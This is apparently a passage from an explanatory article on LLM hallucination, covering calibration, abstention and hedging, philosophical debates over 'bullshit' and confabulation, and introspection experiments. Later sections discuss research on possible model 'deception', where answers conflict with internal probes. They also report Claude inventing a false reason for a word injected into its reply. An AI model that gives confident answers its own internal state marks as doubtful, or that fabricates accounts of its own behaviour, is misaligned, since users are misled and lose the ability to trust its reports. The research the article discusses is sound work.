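| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 52% → 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 39% → 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | – | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | – | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.95 | – | 4% |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model output "yes" for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Its *d*′ was then slightly higher than those of the three commercial models, though they answered far more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash output "yes" for 96% of the questions and got 93% right, so its "yes" was usually justified but did little to identify the questions it got wrong.

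The small models could have improved just by learning which trivia questions tend to be hard. To test this, Park and colleagues first taught models some made-up facts and then trained them on ordinary trivia as before. The models became better at judging whether they knew the made-up facts, although they had never been trained to do so. The improvement also carried over to other sets of questions and other languages. This makes it more likely that the training helped the models use information about their own knowledge. But the best of the small models still said "yes" to nearly a third of the questions it got wrong.

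### Hedging instead of declining

A model can give an answer while expressing doubt about it. Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty about each answer. On their definition, a model should express confidence if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and uncertainty if it might well give a conflicting one. DeepSeek-V3 would have failed this standard when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates without expressing doubt.

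The proposal would give users many correct answers that they would lose if the model abstained. A model might know the answers to 50 questions and have an even chance of being right on 50 others. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, it should decline all 50 uncertain questions, which would withhold about 25 correct answers. If it hedged instead, users would still get those answers, with a warning that they might be wrong. The 25 or so false answers would carry the same warning, so they would no longer be hallucinations in the sense of false statements presented as fact.

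Hedging has to vary with the model's uncertainty, because a warning on every answer would not help users decide which ones to check. Hedging also adds little when a guess is nearly worthless, such as a date with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Its value also depends on how users respond, and Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from people who ignore warnings about low confidence.

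Yona and colleagues say that current models convey their uncertainty poorly, but they cite encouraging results from prompting, further training and methods that use a model's internal states. Standard tests may not reward this progress, because they typically grade replies as right, wrong or declined. Kalai and colleagues used these categories too, but they would like tests to handle hedged replies such as "I would guess".

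### Errors that better scoring leaves in place

Yona and colleagues argue that neither penalties nor hedging can help with an error that a model has no way of detecting. They discuss OpenAI's attempt to train a model to confess its misconduct, which did not carry over to hallucinations, and conclude that training cannot make a model report errors that it does not represent internally. They call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to remove them.

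Under the threshold rule, if a model's internal estimate gives a false answer a 95% chance of being correct, answering has a positive expected score even at a penalty of 9. Training could teach the model to lower its confidence in all answers of that kind, but it would then decline to give the true ones too. Cheang and colleagues found this problem in a Llama model they trained to decline. When its errors came from strong learned associations, it declined about as often as it did on questions it would have answered correctly.

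Despite this objection, current models may not have reached this limit. In the SimpleQA experiment, comparing two answers improved the scores of all four large models at every stated penalty, without giving them any new facts. Some of the errors in their ordinary answers could therefore be detected from the models' own output.

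## What it would mean for a model to have a sense of its own ignorance

People who disagree about whether a language model has a sense of its own ignorance often mean different things by the phrase. It can refer to a pattern in the model's answers, something in its internal state, a mechanism that makes it decline to answer, or an awareness that the model can report. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

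### Four meanings

| Meaning | An example with an unknown birthday | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical trace in the output | The model gives a different date each time | Answers that vary are wrong more often |
| An internal state that tracks not knowing | The internal state differs between this person and a famous one | A probe or feature separates known from unknown on new questions |
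| A state that also controls behavior | The difference makes the model decline | Changing the state changes whether the model declines |
| Awareness the model can report | The model states that it doesn't know, because of that state | Changing the state changes the report, and the model could not have worked it out from its own answers |

In the least demanding sense, a model's ignorance only has to leave a trace in its output. A model's answers vary more on some questions than on others, and unlike the variation in rolls of a die, this helps predict errors. To detect it, someone has to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. A model may also be unable to report a state that controls its behavior, just as people need a meter to find out their blood sugar level even though their bodies adjust it all day.

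Many writers accept that models have a sense of their own ignorance in one meaning of the phrase but not in another. Farquhar and colleagues found a trace of ignorance in models' answers but doubt that the models know they have this information. The philosopher Ethan Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, accepts that a model computes probabilities. After "I knocked my pencil off of my", for example, it might give "desk" a probability of 50% and "table" 10%. But Landes denies that the model cares whether its answer is right, because "There's nothing there to do the caring."

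The features that make Claude decline questions about unfamiliar names don't settle whether Claude cares, since they might work even if it doesn't. But Landes also writes that models state false things as confidently as true ones. That claim is about behavior, and a model that declines questions more often when it would get them wrong is evidence against it.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the best-known argument about caring about truth in 2024, when they proposed that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Fisher (2024), in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, the politician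 ignores it.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish two forms of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They conclude that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, and may produce hard bullshit if they have intentions. Their argument for soft bullshit is meant to hold in either case, because a chatbot with no intentions does not intend to convey truths, and one that has intentions, they argue, aims to produce convincing text.

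The first half of this argument has little bearing on ignorance. A thermometer has no intention of conveying truths, but its reading still depends on the temperature. A model could likewise lack that intention and still have very good information about which of its answers are wrong.

Landes compares a friend who always understates how long he slept with one who makes up a number. A listener who knows the first friend's habit can learn something from his lie, but can learn nothing about the second friend's sleep from the made-up number. Unlike that number, a model's answers have some connection to the truth, whether or not anything in the model cares about it, because ten matching answers to a question are more likely to be right than ten different ones.

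Fisher doubts that the charge of indifference applies to a mindless machine. Indifference may be a state of mind, and a system without intentions may not count as a speaker, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees hasn't told anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't require mental states. Under this definition, it means answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

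On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an event Fisher had never heard of. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked but smiling Major. A month later, it answered the same question by saying it had no record of the incident. Fisher acknowledges that other users could still get false stories, so the change may not have lasted. But a system that checked its answers before showing them would no longer be bullshitting under this definition, even if the check was unreliable.

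Fisher's definition makes the dispute partly empirical. Fisher wrote in 2024 that, as far as anyone knew, language models did not assess the truth of their output. The following year, Anthropic described a refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to whether a name is familiar. The circuit can stop some false answers before they start, but it does not examine the answer itself. Whether this counts as assessing truth is debatable. It seems closer to checking whether the model knows enough to answer.

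Other critics want to judge the output and leave the process aside. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, in *Output first*, sets out three objections that Gunkel and Coghlan raised in 2025:

- Models that developers have trained to be correct seem to track the truth to some degree, so they are not wholly indifferent to it.
- Comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it as something that could have cared about the truth, which is doubtful.
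- If indifference is enough, everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, including its correct and useful answers.

Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims. A list of five articles that don't exist would qualify, while a report that finds real flaws in a draft paper would not. This definition fits ordinary use of the word better, but it doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so a false birthday would be bullshit whether the model had no signal of its ignorance or a perfect one.

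Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan did not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. Routledge also finds Hicks and colleagues' argument incoherent in its broader aims, and presents evidence that calling chatbots bullshitters is counterproductive in education. Neither objection depends on whether a model can detect its own ignorance. "Bullshit" is mostly a judgement about a speaker's attitude or the value of what is said, so a researcher who accepts the label still has to find out what information the model has.

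### Confabulation in patients and in models

"Confabulation" has the advantage of describing a failure of memory. Doctors commonly use it for patients with brain damage. After weeks in hospital, a patient with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking, might describe going to the shops yesterday. Split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, may also confabulate when the half that controls speech invents a reason for an action that the other half started.

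The three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai resemble confabulation in several ways. The model lacked a fact, filled the gap with something plausible, and changed its answer when asked again, and there is no reason to think it was hiding the right date. The causes are less alike. A patient confabulates because illness or injury has damaged something that used to work, but a base model invents birthdays as a normal result of its training. Patients may also hold on to a false story when others correct them, whereas ChatGPT could identify many of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them separately.

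In healthy people, the brain can respond differently to true and false memories even when the person can't tell them apart. In a brain-imaging study by Slotnick and Schacter (2004), people sometimes mistook new shapes for similar ones they had studied. Some visual areas of the brain were more active for shapes they really had seen, even though they reported both kinds as familiar. Similarly, a probe can find a difference inside a model between answers that the model gives with equal confidence.

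Researchers have also given "confabulation" technical meanings that don't match one another. For Farquhar and colleagues, it is a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between attempts. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define it by rewording the question and changing the instructions and sampling settings. They divide wrong answers into three groups:

- If any version of the question gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion".
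- If no version gets the right answer but at least one gets an expression of doubt, it counts as uncertainty and not as a hallucination.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, it is a confabulation.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a puzzle. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

A model that always repeats the myth about using ten percent of the brain would be confabulating according to Kim and colleagues but not according to Farquhar and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' groups also depend on how many rewordings of a question researchers try. For the typical question among the semantic illusions, a Gemma model answered only 17% of rewordings correctly, and a Llama model 13%. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses. A model guessing at random 30 times would have an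 8% chance of naming the right birthday at least once, and it would almost certainly get a question with four options right at least once.

Kim and colleagues used these groups to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. Detection methods flagged answers that expressed doubt more often than confident errors, so some of their apparent success comes from cases where the model had already warned the user. For confabulations, measuring the model's internal state was more informative than measuring its output. A model can therefore have some internal sign of an error even when no version of the question gets it to express doubt.

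### Guesses and lies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, that a model gives its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small." Alexander compares a model to a student taking a test with no penalty for wrong answers. As a student, Alexander guessed on multiple-choice questions but never answered a history question with "John Smith", even though a common name has a tiny chance of being right. A student with no shame could even write a whole essay about how Thomas Edison invented the cotton gin in 1910. Alexander thinks training makes models guess the way this student does.

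On this view, training teaches models to produce likely text, but something in them still registers when an answer is missing. That fits the birthday errors well, since a model that spreads its probability over hundreds of dates has information that any one of them is probably wrong. It fits badly with other errors, such as a model giving Chicago a high probability as Barack Obama's birthplace, because the model's own probabilities don't mark that answer as a poor guess.

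In pretraining, any probability a model gives to wrong tokens increases the loss, so Alexander's claim that wrong guesses go unpunished is true of many tests but not of this stage of training. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore does best by spreading its probability over the possible dates rather than settling on one.

As evidence that models know they are guessing, Alexander says that researchers have seen features related to deception become active during hallucinations. He gives no details of the experiment. Several papers from 2022 and 2023 had already suggested that models may be doing something like deceiving when they give false answers despite having better information inside them. In one of them, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) described their classifier as detecting when a model is lying, but they had trained it on true and false sentences, not on cases where a model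 was trying to mislead anyone. The classifier was one of the two methods that Levinstein and Herrmann later found could not handle the word "not".

A feature's name can mislead in the same way, because it comes from the passages in which the feature is active, and passages about deception are full of invented details. A feature that responds to invention in general would be active in a story about a con artist, in a novel and in a made-up biography. Its activity during a hallucination would be good evidence that the model's internal state differs between inventing and recalling. To show that the model knows its chances are low, researchers would also need to find that the feature is more active for worse guesses. To show an intention to deceive, they would need evidence that the model was trying to make the user believe something false. Alexander considered calling hallucinations "lies" but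 decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's answer conflicts with a confident internal signal. It compared the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to answers with the output of a probe on their internal states. In the paper's illustration, a model asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 20%, while the probe correctly favors "no".

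They sorted the disagreements by how sure each side was:

- **Confabulation**: the model confidently gives a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception"**: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. The researchers keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends anything.
- **Heterogeneity**: the model does better on some questions and the probe on others.

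The table shows how often GPT-J and its probe chose the right one of two answers.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True or false statements | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Most disagreements came from confabulation and heterogeneity. Confident conflicts were rare on the first two sets and common only on the true or false statements, where the probe also made many errors. GPT-J's own answers to those statements were about as accurate as random guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the results substantially.

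The probes also had an advantage, since they had learned from many labeled examples and the models from none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. This is hard to explain if the model already had the answers and was withholding them. It seems more likely that the model hadn't learned to use all its information in its replies. Both models are very old by current standards, so the proportions may be different today, but a mismatch between a probe and a model's answer is still not enough to show deception.

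### Asking a model about its own internal state

None of these descriptions settles whether a model can report what is happening inside it. Asking it is not a reliable test, because models have read countless descriptions of people examining their own thoughts and can imitate them. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) gets around this problem by changing the internal state and checking whether the model's report changes too. The main experiment works as follows:

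1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its internal state just before it replies. Subtract the average state for other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its internal state, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the bread pattern to the internal state while the model processes the question and replies.
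4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions bread, and then identifies the thought correctly.

The last condition matters because a model that keeps writing about bread might otherwise infer the reason from its own text.

The researchers tried this with 50 words. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, and the same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so its successes were not just a habit of saying yes. It also did not seem to claim an injected thought merely to mention the injected concept, because it still succeeded in 18% of trials when the prompt let it name any concept if it detected nothing.

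The prompt helped a great deal, though. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model seemed to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. None of the base models they tested detected injections at a rate above its own false-alarm rate. Calibration, by contrast, is usually best in base models and often gets worse with post-training. Signs of ignorance in a model's output and the ability to report internal states may therefore come from different stages of training.

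Another experiment tested Claude's introspection indirectly. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that it was an accident. If they had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its internal state before that word, Claude more often accepted the word as its own, so its answer depended on its earlier internal state. But it then made up a false reason for having said the word, much like a split-brain patient explaining an action.

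Anthropic's researchers say that this ability is highly unreliable. They also require that a model represent the fact that it has a thought before it reports that thought, but they could not test this directly. Their indirect evidence is that the model had to answer a yes-or-no question about the injection, and a mere tendency to write "bread" would not produce an answer.

Others have since found the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, even when the researchers injected the concept only during the first turn of the conversation and asked about it later. Background information about introspection made the Qwen model more accurate but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%. A model's reports can thus depend heavily on the rest of the prompt.

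*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in Qwen and Llama models. The models often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. "Apple" and "dog" were common wrong guesses. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes evidence that detecting an injected concept and identifying it are separate processes. Models may therefore detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is, and then fill in a likely word. The reply would then contain both a correct report about the model's internal state and a hallucination.

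*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes a less interesting explanation that researchers have considered. Injecting a concept changes which text the model predicts, so the prompt's ordinary text may become less likely under those predictions. The model could detect that mismatch without examining its internal state as such. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the effect remained when compared with control conditions, at least for some layers.

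### From an injected concept to a missing fact

A model could be good at detecting strange internal activity, such as an injected concept, but bad at detecting that it lacks an answer. Injecting a concept adds something strong and out of place to the model's internal state. When a model has no birthday stored for a person, nothing has been added, and the situation is not unusual, because training text is full of people about whom a model learns very little.

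Some features inside a model activate in response to unknown names, so a model could report ignorance by detecting that activity. But it could also do this without introspection. Anthropic's researchers point out that Claude's circuit for recognizing names seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts. Just as a librarian may know that the library has no books on a subject without looking at the shelves, a model could correctly reply that it doesn't know a person without examining any attempt to recall facts about them.

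A more relevant experiment would change a signal of ignorance and then ask the model what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues came close to this with Gemma 2 2B, where the feature for unknown names controlled whether the model refused to answer but had little effect on its reports about what it knew. In a larger model studied by Kumaran and colleagues, confidence ratings did depend on an internal state, as genuine reports must. But that model could simply have learned to convert one number into another, with no further awareness of being unsure.

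### How people judge what they know

It would be unfair to expect a model to detect directly that a fact is missing from its memory, because people may not do this either. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1993 that people infer their feeling of knowing from cues, mainly how much comes to mind when they try to remember. In his experiments, people memorized short nonsense strings of letters. Later they recalled as many letters as they could and rated how likely they were to recognize the whole string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they recalled, whether or not the letters were right.

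The ratings were still useful, because most of the letters that came to mind were correct. According to Koriat, people's sense of what they know is fairly accurate for the same reason, and it fails when wrong information comes to mind easily. Someone who strongly associates Obama with Chicago may feel sure that he was born there. Llama's internal state looked much the same for errors of this kind as for correct answers. A signal that misses these errors is not necessarily a worse kind of signal than the human sense of knowing, which can miss them too.

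The cues that seem to guide models also fail in ways we would expect from Koriat's account. In the study by Tamoyan and colleagues, repeating a name may have made it look misleadingly familiar. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest that new training can leave old cues out of date.

These similarities don't show that people and models judge their knowledge by the same mechanism, or equally well. When asked for a stranger's birthday, people have an especially good cue that they don't know it, because usually no date comes to mind. A language model always gives some probability to every date, so it has to rely on other cues, such as how unfamiliar the name is or how thinly the probability is spread across dates.
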